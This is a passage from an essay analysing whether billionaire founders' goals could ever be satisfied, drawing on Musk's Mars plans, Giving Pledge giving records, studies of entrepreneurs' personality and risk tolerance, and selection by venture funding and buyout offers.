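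An offer of money might not appeal to either founder. The one who wants to run the company would turn down a fortune if it meant losing their majority, but would gladly accept a guarantee that they could keep it. The one who wants to influence the whole market would ask how much say the offer gave them over other companies' robots. Some wishes to influence the market can still be satisfied. If the founder only wanted to stop anyone from using robots as weapons, for example, an enforceable ban could be worth more to them than the other 90% of the market.

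## Large projects and causes as the reason for more money

A founder who needs no more comforts, does not care how rich other people are and already controls a company may still want another billion dollars for a project or cause. The value of that money then depends on how much more the project or cause needs, however rich the founder already is.

Some projects have a finite cost, like the $100 billion project in an earlier example. The founder may gamble until they can afford the project, but they need only a limited amount of money for it. A guaranteed sum that covers the cost and a reserve for overruns should therefore end the gambling.

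Other causes could use up any fortune. Giving $1,000 a year to 700 million poor people would cost $700 billion a year, and $10 billion would cover about five days of that. A founder devoted to this cause would always have a use for more money, so they might turn down even an enormous guaranteed share for a gamble that could do more good on average.

Some founders care about a mission only if they lead it. They want to cure a disease themselves, and would be disappointed if another laboratory cured it. More money helps them as long as it keeps them ahead, much as it helps someone who cares about rank. An offer could persuade such a founder to stop competing only if it included the leading role.

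### What Mars was supposed to cost

Elon Musk's plan for a city on Mars allows a rare comparison between a project's stated price and its backer's later wealth. The price comes from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit over the company's turn from charity to business. According to Cyprus Mail, Brockman recalled Musk saying at a meeting in August 2017 that he deserved a majority stake in a for-profit OpenAI and would use it to build a self-sustaining city on Mars, for which he needed $80 billion. Brockman's account deserves some caution because he was on the other side of the lawsuit and was recalling a conversation from almost nine years earlier.

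Just before SpaceX went public in June 2026, Forbes estimated Musk's wealth at $826 billion, according to the Associated Press. That is more than ten times the price Brockman remembered for the city. Inflation since 2017 would raise that price to only a little over $100 billion, so if the price was right, Musk already had far more than the city would cost.

One explanation is that the goal changed. In its filing before going public, SpaceX described a permanent colony of at least one million people that would help humanity survive a disaster on Earth. A budget of $80 billion would leave $80,000 per inhabitant for transport, housing, air and everything else. Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* also reports that Musk announced in February 2026 that a lunar city would come first. He expected the lunar city to take less than ten years and Mars more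 than 20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026).

But Musk had already said in a 2016 talk in Mexico that a self-sustaining city would need about a million inhabitants. This favours another explanation, that $80 billion was always far too little and that Musk's wealth is harder to spend than it looks. At $1 million per inhabitant, the city would cost $1 trillion. Musk's fortune was only slightly larger, at about $1.05 trillion when valued at SpaceX's listing price. Much of it was in unsold shares, mostly in SpaceX, the company that is supposed to build the city.

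The unsold shares are the weaker part of this explanation. At a 24% tax rate, Musk could raise $80 billion by selling about $105 billion of stock, or 10% of his fortune. He couldn't sell that much at once, but he sold more than $16 billion of Tesla stock in 2021 alone, according to *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025). SpaceX raised about $85.7 billion when it went public, and plans to spend the money on AI, rockets and satellites. *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX* (Gioino, 2026) treats all of this as preparation for Mars, since settlers would need robots, communications and AI that can work far from Earth. That may be right, but a mission this broad can justify almost any profitable investment, and nobody can say what it would cost to complete.

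SpaceX has also tied part of Musk's pay to the colony. In January 2026 the board granted him 1 billion shares in 15 parts, each with its own target for the company's market value. He gets none of the shares until a million people live on Mars, and he must still work for SpaceX then. The company gave no date for this, and Musk, who is 55, will be over 75 if it takes more than 20 years.

Musk's existing SpaceX shares give him a stronger financial incentive than the award does. If the company's value rose from $1.77 trillion at its listing to $7.5 trillion, and it issued no new shares, his shares would gain about $2.3 trillion even if nobody went to Mars. The award would add only about a quarter as much. Gioino suggests that the board may have designed the award partly to create excitement about the listing, so it is weak evidence of what Musk himself wants.

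### Why an altruist might count every dollar the same

Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, have argued that donors should value each extra dollar almost as much as the one before. If others spend $100 billion on a cause, a donor's first $1 million barely changes what the cause still needs, so the second million can do about as much good as the first. This is true even if returns diminish sharply over the cause's total spending.

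The utility formula makes this precise. Suppose other people spend S on a cause, the donor adds x, and the good done depends on the total with relative risk aversion γ. The donor's relative risk aversion over their own gift is then

γx/(S + x).

With γ = 1 and S = $100 billion, this is 0.00001 for a donor with $1 million, 0.09 for one with $10 billion and 0.5 for one with $100 billion. The donor with $1 million should be almost indifferent to risk, while the one with $100 billion should be noticeably cautious.

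The founder from the earlier example, who can take a sure $10 billion or gamble on $10 trillion with $1 billion left after a loss, might plan to give everything to one cause. With γ = 1, the chance of winning that justifies the gamble depends on how much others spend:

| Others spend on the cause | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| $100 billion | 1.9% |
| $1 trillion | 0.4% |
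| So much that the founder makes no difference to returns | 0.09% |

With the same values, the same founder would need a one in four chance of winning to take the gamble for a cause nobody else supports, and about a one in 270 chance for a cause with $1 trillion behind it. An altruist can therefore accept much longer odds than a selfish person, but only when other people pay for most of the work. Few other people fund the neglected fields Sam Bankman-Fried cared about, which is why Rob Wiblin leaned toward the sure sum there.

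A donor should also take less risk if the cause's other supporters could lose money at the same time. If they all hold shares in similar technology companies, a crash leaves the cause short of money when the donor has least to give, and each dollar the donor still has becomes more valuable to the cause. The argument for taking big risks is strongest when a donor's losses are unrelated to other supporters' losses.

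### Bankman-Fried and double or nothing

Bankman-Fried took the linear view further than almost anyone else in public. In a 2020 Twitter thread, he considered a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 to one. A person with $100,000 and logarithmic utility should stake about $10,000. He wrote that he would stake about $50,000 because his utility was closer to linear. Someone with fully linear utility would stake the full $100,000.

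In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried on a podcast whether he would take a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything vanish. Bankman-Fried said he would play, and keep playing, provided that the new Earth added as much value as the old one. Cowen objected that this would end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to an "enormously valuable existence".

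Each round multiplies the average number of Earths by 1.02. After ten rounds the average is 1.22, but there is a 99.88% chance that nothing is left and a 0.12% chance that there are 1,024 Earths. A person who values every Earth equally should still accept these odds. Most people see the near-certain loss as a reason to reject the assumption that value keeps growing in proportion to the number of Earths. With logarithmic utility, no finite prize could justify even one round, because losing everything counts as infinitely bad.

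Another reply is that even if value is linear, the good done by money is not. Two Earths might be twice as good as one, but a charity with twice the budget usually does less than twice as much good. Bankman-Fried's caveat about the second Earth shows that he understood this kind of problem. He would have needed the same caveat for his fortune once he had billions to give to small fields.

A third objection is that other people share the loss. Nobody else on Earth agreed to play Cowen's game, and FTX's customers had not agreed to finance risky investments. Charities that had counted on Bankman-Fried's donations also lost them when the company failed. An altruist who includes these losses should gamble less than one who counts only the money left to donate, and the losses can be substantial compared with the good the donor hoped to do.

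### What signers of the Giving Pledge have given

If rich people want money for a cause, they should eventually spend it on one. The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, asks billionaires to promise at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. Neither that promise nor the Anthropic founders' plan to give away 80% of their wealth is legally binding. The company's filing describes the founders' plan as voluntary and revocable, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

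*Why Give Away your Wealth?* (Sadeh, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2014) compared signers of the Giving Pledge with other American billionaires. Of 472 people on a 2013 rich list, 76 had signed, and those who had made their own money were 19 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had inherited it. The paper also classified sentences in the signers' public letters and found that a wish to have an impact was central. Some signers wrote that more spending would not make their families happier. People with a mission would be expected to give these reasons, but so would people who wanted to make a good impression in a public letter.

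Collins and colleagues at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, checked how much signers had given by 2025. Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year, 32 were still billionaires. Their combined wealth had grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation. That is about 9% a year before inflation, though they report almost 19% because they ignore compounding. On average, these 32 had given away 17.8% of their wealth. Only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away more than half.

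This measure is unfavorable to people who gave early, because it divides a signer's total gifts by those gifts plus the signer's current wealth. Suppose someone with $2 billion gave away $1 billion in 2010 and the other $1 billion grew to $4 billion. By this measure they have given 20%, although they gave half of what they had at the time. Living signers can also still keep the promise in their wills.

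Of 22 American signers who had died, eight had given away at least half their wealth, counting lifetime gifts and bequests, though some estates were still unsettled.

In a statement quoted by Lutz (2025) in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge*, the Giving Pledge called the review "misleading" for relying on incomplete data and leaving out gifts to foundations. The first complaint is fair, since donors can give anonymously and the researchers admit that their record is incomplete. The second is mostly wrong, because gifts to foundations make up $164 billion of the $206 billion the review counts. A spokeswoman also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the pledge had mobilised billions and that each signer gives in their own way (*Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?*, 2025).

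Chuck Collins, who co-wrote the review, doesn't blame the billionaires for getting richer and says their wealth grows faster than they give. *The man who dies rich dies disgraced* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Buffett has given away more than $60 billion since 2006, but his shares grew faster than he could give, and he admitted that his original plan was not "feasible". Signing the pledge is also a poor guide to who gives most. The financier George Soros never signed it but has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune, compared with 30% for Buffett (Fortune, 2026).

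A donor who expects their shares to grow and wants to give more later can put them in a foundation now, where they can still grow. John Doerr, an early investor in Google, and his wife Anne gave their foundation shares worth about $34 million between 2001 and 2016, largely in fast-growing companies. The foundation has made an estimated $583 million in grants and still holds $227 million. The hope of growth therefore explains why a donor would delay spending, but not why they would keep owning the shares. A founder may have another reason to keep them, since American law limits how much of one company a private foundation can hold, and a founder who gives away too many shares could lose control of the company.

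Money may also stay in a foundation for a long time before anyone uses it. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 the median payout among the 144 American private foundations with more than $1 billion was 5.1% of assets, when the law requires about 5%. If these foundations were waiting for better opportunities, their payouts would probably vary more with their causes and cluster less closely around the legal minimum. The foundations of the living first-year signers paid out more, with a median of 9.2% in 2023.

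### Gates's deadline and Feeney's empty fortune

In May 2025 Gates said he would give 99% of his Microsoft stock to the Gates Foundation over 20 years, and that the foundation would close in 2045. The stock was worth $107 billion and the foundation already had $75 billion, a total he rounded up to about $200 billion. The foundation's director expected it to spend $9 billion to $10 billion a year.

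Collins and colleagues point out that this leaves out investment growth. If the combined $182 billion earned 5% a year after inflation and the foundation spent $10 billion a year, it would still have about $150 billion in 2045. To spend everything by then, it would have to spend about $14.6 billion a year. Buffett has since stopped giving to the foundation, after contributing $48 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation*).

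The deadline makes the promise easier to check, because the foundation can't let its assets grow forever while claiming that it will do more good later. If its returns are higher, it has to spend more. If annual spending is still near $10 billion in the 2030s, the foundation is unlikely to meet the deadline.

Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away his whole $8 billion fortune through his foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies. The foundation began spending down its assets in 2012 and closed in 2020. Feeney lived in a modest apartment in San Francisco and died in 2023. Of the 22 signers who have died, only he gave away everything while alive. He stopped even though his causes could surely have used another $8 billion. He apparently thought the money was useful only once someone spent it.

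People like Feeney disappear from the lists that researchers use to study billionaires. Seven of the first-year American signers fell below $1 billion largely because of their gifts. Studies that cover only current billionaires therefore undercount people who wanted money for a cause and then spent it. MacKenzie Scott may eventually drop off the lists too. She received $38 billion in her 2019 divorce from Jeff Bezos, had given away almost $19 billion by the end of 2024, and has promised to continue "until the safe is empty".

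### Billionaires who fund moonshots

Some rich people pursue a mission by investing instead of giving. UBS's 2026 report identifies 440 "moonshot billionaires", who put large sums into ambitious and risky technologies such as life extension, new energy sources and advanced robots. They are 13.3% of all billionaires but hold 28.4% of billionaire wealth, or $5.6 trillion. Since 2020 their wealth has grown by 19.3% a year, more than twice as fast as that of billionaires overall (Gioino, 2026, *Some of today's billionaires seemingly want to live forever*). Their average age is 58, compared with 66 for all billionaires, and 413 of the 440 are men.

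The figures can't show whether ambition made them rich. AI accounts for nearly 40% of the group's wealth, and AI companies rose enormously in value over these years. Someone whose AI company failed would be less likely to be a billionaire and so to be counted. People can also fund risky projects more easily after their fortunes have grown.

The investments are less daring than they sound, given the size of the investors' fortunes. A member of UBS's project team described investments of $100 million, $200 million or even $1 billion that could become worthless. The average moonshot billionaire has about $12.7 billion, so these losses would be 0.8%, 1.6% and 8% of that fortune. The economist Joel Mokyr, who contributed to the report, says billionaires fund longevity research partly because they can afford to lose the money.

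Mokyr also says that some of them seem to want to live forever. A company that doubled human lifespans would make its owners extremely rich, and it could also give them longer lives and the satisfaction of helping humanity. It is therefore hard to tell from these investors' choice of investments which of the three they want most.

### Telling a mission from a rationalisation

A founder who likes being rich can always say that the money is for a cause, and may believe it. The most direct check is whether the founder spends a large share of the fortune on the cause and gives up that money. John (2026), in *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*, reports that these gifts came to less than 0.3% of Bezos's stake. Bezos has also pledged $10 billion to his Earth Fund, but it has spent only about a quarter of that and would need to spend about $1.9 billion a year to finish in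 the four years left. One year of low spending is weak evidence, since a donor may need time to find good projects, but that excuse is much harder to believe after 20 years.

A fixed target is harder to fake because other people can see when the founder reaches it. If a project needs $80 billion, a sincere founder who has the money should either start paying for it or explain why the estimate was wrong and give a new one. Costs rise, and a first estimate for a city on another planet was bound to be poor, but it is suspicious if the price goes up whenever the founder's wealth does. A cause such as ending poverty has no fixed price, so other people have to judge the founder by a deadline, like Gates's, or a promised rate of spending.

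The best sign that a founder cares about the result and not about leading is being glad when someone else succeeds. Suppose a founder has a 20% chance of building a cheap fusion plant and a rival has an independent 50% chance. If they compete, the chance that at least one succeeds is 60%. If the founder gives the rival all their staff and money, the rival's chance rises to 70%. A founder who only wants cheap fusion should do this, but one who only wants to be the inventor should refuse, because their own chance would fall from 20% to zero. Someone who wants both should agree only if the rival's success is worth more than two-thirds as much to them as their own.

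Congratulating a rival is easy, so founders show commitment to a cause more clearly when they share their discoveries, fund competitors or step aside. By Brockman's account, Musk did the opposite in 2017, when he rejected a proposed division of OpenAI's shares and said he would withhold new funding until the matter was settled.

People may also refuse to step aside because they sincerely believe others would do harm. In Fortune (2025), the investor Peter Thiel says he warned Musk that Gates would choose who received the money Musk had promised to charity. Thiel says Musk replied that giving it to Gates would be "much worse" than leaving it to his children. Someone who distrusts a rival this much should be able to name safeguards that would change their mind, such as an independent board or a binding limit on what the rival may do. If no safeguard would be enough, they probably want to lead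 for its own sake.

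## What studies find about founders' drive and appetite for risk

Heirs, status, control and missions could keep anyone going, not just rich founders. If founders are unusual, comparing them with other people should show how they differ. Psychologists and economists have made such comparisons for more than sixty years, mostly of drive and willingness to take risks.

### Need for achievement

The best-known early argument comes from the American psychologist David McClelland, who wrote in *The Achieving Society* (1961) that people differ in their need for achievement, a desire to do difficult things well, and that a strong need leads people into business. He measured it by asking people to make up stories about pictures and counting how often the stories were about doing something well. He expected people with a strong need for achievement to prefer moderate risks to long shots such as lotteries,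 which take no skill to win.

Collins, Hanges and Locke (2004) combined 41 studies and found that people with more achievement motivation were more likely to choose a career as an entrepreneur and to do well in it. Zhao and Seibert (2006) combined 23 studies that compared entrepreneurs with managers. The entrepreneurs were more conscientious, more open to new experiences, less prone to worry and less agreeable. Each difference was small. Together the traits had a correlation of 0.37 with being an entrepreneur, accounting for about 14% of the variation.

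Rauch and Frese (2007) argued that narrow traits such as achievement motivation should predict success better than broad ones. But even scales designed for entrepreneurs predict it weakly. Danilovska, Klados and colleagues (2026) note in *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* that pooled studies typically find correlations below 0.3 between these scales and business performance. Correlations that low leave more than 91% of the variation in performance unexplained.

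### A choice between $5 and a lottery

Founders and employees often work in different places, which makes them hard to compare. Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, reduced this problem by surveying 999 people who worked in buildings where one company, CIC, rents offices to startups and other organisations in Boston, Cambridge and St. Louis. About 185 were founders and about 560 were employees who had never filed for a patent.

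Respondents rated how much they enjoyed taking risks in general and with money. For taking part, they could choose a guaranteed $5 gift card or an entry in a draw for a $2,000 one. An entry was worth $2 on average, which implies about a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning.

Founders scored 22% to 41% higher than these employees on the three measures. Chief executives and other leaders who had not founded their companies scored 13% to 24% higher than the employees, which is more than half the founders' margin. Founders also had a greater need for achievement than employees did, but did not clearly differ from the other leaders on that trait. Some of what seems special about founders may therefore be true of company leaders in general.

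The draw does not measure risk aversion in the sense of γ. A person with γ = 0, who values every dollar equally, would take the $5, because it is worth more than the draw's $2 average. Anyone who entered the draw was giving up $3 on average for some other reason, such as the fun of imagining a $2,000 win. Even among people who rated their general risk tolerance at 7 or below out of 10, 59% entered. Many people apparently like a long shot when it costs them almost nothing, so entering the draw is weak evidence that someone would risk a large sum.

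Kerr and colleagues also measured everyone only once, so running a startup may have made the founders more comfortable with risk. Founders may also call themselves risk-takers because others expect it of them. The gap between founders and other leaders was smallest for the draw, the only measure based on a choice, which suggests that founders exaggerate a little.

### Teenagers who broke the rules

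A survey that began before people chose their careers avoids the problem of timing. Levine and Rubinstein (2016), in *Smart and Illicit*, used one that followed 12,686 Americans from 1979, when they were 15 to 22. The study classed self-employed people as entrepreneurs if their businesses were incorporated. Incorporation limits what an owner can lose, which is most useful for large and risky investments. The unincorporated group included many carpenters and truck drivers.

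Levine and Rubinstein built an index of illicit activity from 20 questions the survey had asked in 1980, on subjects such as shoplifting, fighting, drugs and contact with the police. People who later ran incorporated businesses scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on it than people who worked for a salary. They were twice as likely to have taken something by force, and almost 40% more likely to have been stopped by the police. They had also done better on a test of reasoning and reading.

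Test scores and rule-breaking together predicted more than each did separately. For a teenager at the 75th percentile on the test and slightly above average in rule-breaking, the combination raised the odds of running an incorporated business by 6.6%. If 5% of otherwise similar people ran one, about 5.3% of these teenagers would. An extra $100,000 a year in family income, enough to move a family from the 10th percentile to the 90th, raised the odds by more than 55%.

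Breaking rules is also different from liking risk. In 2006 the survey asked people the lowest price they would accept for an item with an uncertain future value that averaged $5,000. After Levine and Rubinstein accounted for other traits, the answers were not strongly related to teenage rule-breaking.

### Personality inferred from tweets

Surveys reach few successful founders, so some researchers study what founders write in public. *The impact of founder personalities on startup success* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023) used IBM software that estimates 30 aspects of personality from the words in a person's Twitter posts. It compared 4,400 founders whose companies had raised more than $100,000 with 6,685 employees in 112 occupations that contain hardly any founders, such as cashiers, detectives and zoologists. A computer model using only these personality estimates could tell founders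 from employees with 82.5% accuracy.

An earlier version of the study, *The Science of Startups* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023), gives each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The largest difference was in adventurousness, at 0.92. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the average founder is more adventurous than about 82% of employees, and a randomly chosen founder is more adventurous than a randomly chosen employee about 74% of the time.

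Adventurousness here means a preference for variety, novelty and starting new things, not gambling. Founders seem quite careful on related measures, scoring higher than employees on cautiousness (d = 0.50) and slightly lower on excitement-seeking (−0.21). They also scored higher on striving for achievement (0.59) and much lower on modesty (−0.79).

The method can detect differences in how people present themselves, which probably reflect personality to some extent. But founders use Twitter partly to attract customers, investors and staff, and a founder who writes about launching a product will sound more adventurous than a cashier who writes about the weekend. McCarthy and colleagues argue that personality is stable in adults, so it must influence a company's success and not the reverse. However, the software analyses people's words, which change with their circumstances. The researchers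 themselves cite evidence that business failure affects how entrepreneurs write online.

The researchers probably also made the differences between founders and employees look larger by excluding employees in jobs that founders often hold, such as chief technology officer and creative director. Those employees were the most likely to resemble founders. Founders also differed a good deal from one another, and fell into six personality groups.

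### A questionnaire based on famous founders

Danilovska and colleagues reported even larger differences in a study published in June 2026. They compared 6,142 successful founders with 2,004 senior corporate managers and 1,861 people who hoped to start a company. Most of the founders had raised over $1 million, had annual revenues above $1 million or had sold a company for more than $3 million. Everyone rated themselves on statements about six qualities, including resilience, curiosity and courage in making decisions. The founders' average ratings were higher on all six, with d between 0.83 and 1.77. The gap was largest for resilience and smallest for courage, the quality closest to risk tolerance.

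These figures are probably too high. The researchers wrote the questionnaire's statements after reading the autobiographies of founders such as Elon Musk, Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos and interviewing investors and mentors. The questionnaire therefore partly measures how much people see themselves as the kind of founder those books describe, and successful founders have good reason to see themselves that way. The founders answered it between 2015 and 2017, after they had succeeded, and the study excluded unsuccessful founders.

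The paper also contains a second analysis, which weights each statement by how closely it is connected with the quality in question and finds much smaller differences. On these weighted scores, founders and managers were about equally resilient. The test results imply that a person's group accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in resilience, while the simple averages imply almost 40%. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, so the large values of d are weak evidence.

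### Self-made and inherited millionaires

If wealth made people more willing to take risks, heirs should be as willing as people who made their own money. Leckelt, König and colleagues (2022) tested this in Germany in *The personality traits of self-made and inherited millionaires*, comparing 1,125 people with at least €1 million to 23,721 with less than €800,000. The millionaires were less prone to worry (d = −0.50) and more open to experience (d = 0.33), but the largest difference was in willingness to take risks (d = 0.63).

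The table shows how people rated that willingness from 0 to 10, after adjustment for age, sex and education.

| Main source of wealth | At least €1 million | Less than €800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Own business or self-employment | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Inheritance, gifts or marriage | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Mixed or unclear | 6.6 | 5.1 |

Self-made millionaires were one point more willing to take risks than people who inherited or married into their money. This suggests that wealth itself does not make people bold, although the study included only 136 such heirs and spouses, so their average is uncertain. Most of the difference between self-made millionaires and people without €1 million also appears among those who built more modest wealth through their own businesses. This group scored 6.3, compared with 5.1 for most people without €1 million, and self-made millionaires scored only half a point higher than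 this group.

Among self-made millionaires, the richer ones were more willing to take risks. This could be because willingness to take risks helps people get richer, but a survey of millionaires leaves out people who took similar risks and lost.

The sample also includes no billionaires. Only 61 people had €10 million or more, and the richest had at most €131 million. An earlier German study, *The rich are different* (Leckelt, Richter and colleagues, 2019), surveyed 130 people with at least €1 million in financial assets and found that they were more narcissistic than the general population. The larger study did not measure narcissism, which may be closer to a wish for rank than risk tolerance is.

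### Why start a company that pays badly?

What people give up to found a company could reveal more about their drive and appetite for risk than what they write about themselves. Levine and Rubinstein cite a line of research, including Hamilton (2000) and Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen (2002), which finds that the median self-employed American earns less than a comparable employee. Hall and Woodward (2010) found that typical founders backed by venture capital, money from investors who specialise in young companies, were also poorly paid for the risk.

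A simplified example shows why this is puzzling. Suppose someone with no savings can earn $2 million over ten years in a job, or found a company and earn $1 million in salary with a 2% chance of making another $100 million. The company pays $3 million on average, so a person with γ = 0 should choose it. But to a person with γ = 1, it is worth only as much as a guaranteed $1.1 million, so they should choose the job.

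Several things could still lead someone to found the company. For overconfidence and independence, the table assumes that γ = 1.

| Explanation | What would justify founding the company |
|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | A γ of about 0.2 or less |
| Overconfidence | A belief that the chance of success is 15% instead of 2% |
| Love of independence | Valuing being one's own boss as much as an extra $85,000 a year |
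| Hope of a very large win | Wanting something that only the $100 million could buy, or enjoying the hope itself |

When people in the American survey left a salaried job to run an unincorporated business, the median change in their earnings was a fall of $0.85 an hour, after adjusting for age, education and similar factors. The true fall may be smaller, because self-employed people tend to underreport their income. A mild preference for independence could explain such a small loss. Hurst and Pugsley (2011) also point to the appeal of being one's own boss.

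The typical owner of an incorporated business earned about 50% more per hour than the typical employee. Part of the reason is that these owners had already earned well as employees, but their earnings also rose when they became owners, so they do not seem to lose income by the change. Among white men who worked full time, the group Levine and Rubinstein analysed, average yearly earnings rose 29% and hourly earnings 18% when they became incorporated owners. The median increase was only about a third as large, so a minority of big successes pulled up the average.

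Earlier studies therefore found low pay partly because they counted carpenters and truck drivers as entrepreneurs. The puzzle remains for founders backed by venture capital, whose rewards depend much more on rare successes. Risk tolerance, overconfidence and the hope of a large win are all plausible explanations for their choice, and the decision to found a company is consistent with any of them.

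The difference matters once such a founder is rich and someone offers a guaranteed share. A founder with a γ near zero might refuse it for a small chance of far more. An overconfident founder might also refuse, but could change their mind if they learned the true odds. A founder who loves independence could accept if the deal left them in charge. A founder who wanted something that costs $100 million should already be satisfied.

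### Most owners do not want a large business

Founding a company is not itself a sign of great ambition. Hurst and Pugsley found that most small-business owners do not want their business to grow. For example, a plumber who leaves an employer to work alone may want to choose the hours and customers without wanting to manage twenty other plumbers.

Even incorporation is a weak sign of a large business. In the American survey, the median incorporated business had two employees in the year its owner began running it full time. The average was 23, because a few were much larger. The founders who end up controlling huge companies come mostly from this small minority, so averages for all business owners are weak evidence about them.

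### Traits that fit a person who could have enough

All these studies measure drive, openness to new things or willingness to take risks. A person can score high on all three and still have aims that a finite fortune would satisfy. McClelland's achievers, for example, want to do hard things well, and many hard things can be finished. Suppose a founder loves difficult engineering, gets bored easily and would bet their savings on a new idea. They might sell their first company for $50 million, spend five years designing a quieter aircraft engine and never think about money again.

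Conversely, a cautious heir with no interest in new ideas might want the family fortune to grow forever but refuse to risk any of it. That person would score low on every measure in these studies and still have a goal with no end point.

Risk tolerance is especially easy to misread because it can change completely once a person reaches a target. The founder described earlier, who wanted only to complete a $100 billion project, would accept a very small chance of success before having the money. A survey taken then would show an extraordinary appetite for risk, but one taken after the founder had paid for the project might show none.

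*Personality Traits of Entrepreneurs* (Kerr, Kerr and Xu, 2017) reviews research on founders' need for achievement, attitudes to risk and goals as three separate areas. Whether a founder could ever have enough depends mainly on their goals.

### Questions that would test it directly

A better survey would ask about sums so large that ordinary wants no longer matter. It could return to the earlier choice and ask founders for the lowest chance of winning $10 trillion at which they would give up a certain $10 billion, then repeat the question with a prize a hundred times larger. If a founder's answer hardly changed, that founder's aims would probably be satiable.

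The survey should also ask respondents what they want the extra money for and how much they would need for that purpose. To distinguish between control, rank and mission as motives, it could vary whether the prize comes with voting rights, whether rivals receive the same amount and whether the money goes directly to a cause.

The closest researchers have come is to ask millionaires how much more wealth would make them a point happier. But people can want money for reasons other than happiness, and the question involved no risk of the millionaires losing what they had.

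To find out whether founders were unusual from the beginning, researchers would need to survey them before they succeeded and follow all of them, including those who failed or sold early. They would also need a comparison group with similar wealth, such as heirs, because having $10 billion might change how even a typical person answers.

Answers to such questions would still be imperfect, because few people can imagine the difference between $10 trillion and $1,000 trillion, and a founder who is raising money has good reason to sound as if no amount would be enough. Choices with real money at stake are better evidence, and many founders face one when a buyer offers to make them rich if they sell their company and stop.

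## How successive filters change who is left at the top

People who make very large fortunes by founding companies pass through four filters. They start a company, persuade investors to fund it, keep it alive while staying in charge, and then face a buyout offer. People drop out at every stage, so each filter can change what share of those who remain have aims that are never satisfied.

The effect depends on how often each type of founder passes. Take the odds, meaning the number of founders with non-satiating aims divided by the number without. A filter changes them like this:

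new odds = old odds × (pass rate of founders with non-satiating aims) / (pass rate of the others).

If 100 of 1,000 founders have ambition that does not stop, and a filter lets through 20% of them but only 10% of the others, then 20 of the ambitious founders and 90 of the others remain. The ambitious founders' share has risen from 10% to 18%. Each filter like this doubles the odds that a remaining founder has such ambition, so four in a row would raise the share from 10% to 64%.

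Starting a company is probably a weak filter for ambition that does not stop. Founders seem to have more drive than other people, but most business owners don't want a large business. Venture funding is far more selective. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that fewer than one in 400 American companies receives it, yet these companies make up about half of all stock-market listings.

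### What venture investors look for

Gompers and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. For each company a firm funds, it considers about 100, meets the managers of 28, discusses ten among its partners and investigates about five in detail. Of the firms surveyed, 47% ranked the founding or management team as the most important factor in this choice, while 37% chose something about the business, such as the product or the market. And 44% said they often invest on gut feeling.

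When the investors listed the qualities they want in a team, more than two-thirds mentioned ability. Industry experience came second, followed by passion, experience of founding companies and teamwork. They did not list boundless ambition. Passion comes closest, and Californian investors were more likely to mention it, but the survey did not define the word.

Still, the way these investors make money gives them a reason to prefer founders who aim very high. Those who set a target for each investment wanted 5.5 times their money on average, and early-stage investors wanted 7.5 times. Many startups return nothing, so a few have to return much more than the target. For example, a fund might put $10 million into each of 20 companies and need $600 million back. If ten fail and nine return $20 million each, the last one has to return $420 million.

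Two hypothetical founders each own 25% of their own company, and the fund owns 10% of each company. The first founder has a 50% chance of selling for $200 million. The second will refuse any such sale and has a 3% chance of building a company worth $10 billion. Otherwise, both companies are worthless. The fund's stake is worth $10 million on average with the first founder and $30 million with the second. If the fund could back 100 founders of the second type, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them succeeded.

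Each founder has only one company. For a founder with γ = 1 and $1 million in savings, the first plan is as good as having $7.1 million for certain and the second is as good as having $1.3 million, so such a founder should plan to sell. The fund would therefore do better with someone who is less averse to risk, who wants something that only billions can buy, or who overestimates the chance of success.

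An investor's preference can change once a company receives a large offer, because a sale would lock in a gain. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gornall 2019) cites research on how venture capitalists induce founding teams to sell. So investors may choose founders who aim very high and later press them to sell.

### Staying in charge

Most funded founders do not take their company public. At the surveyed firms, an average of 12% of finished investments had ended in a stock market listing. Gompers and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only about a third of venture-backed companies still have a founder as chief executive when they list. Together, these figures suggest that about four in 100 finished investments end with a founder taking the company public, although they come from different samples.

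This filter probably favours people who care about control. Investors told the researchers that they were relatively inflexible about board control, so a founder who keeps it has usually bargained hard or had a company that many investors wanted. Wasserman's work on founders suggests that people who mainly want to be rich have good reason to give up control.

The company also has to survive, and an appetite for risk can make that less likely. If bold founders' companies are half as likely to survive as those of cautious founders, this filter halves the ratio of bold founders to cautious ones. Patience, however, helps a company survive. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which the companies that maximise expected profits for their owners are not the ones most likely to survive. These companies pay dividends once their reserves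 reach a certain level, so a long enough run of losses bankrupts them. Founders who leave all the money in the business give it a better chance, whether they want a bigger company or just have nothing to spend the money on.

### Five offers to sell

A hypothetical group of 1,000 founders, all still in charge, includes 100 who would rarely stop for any sum. Each founder receives five buyout offers over the years. The 100 refuse 90% of the time, and the other 900 refuse half the time. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

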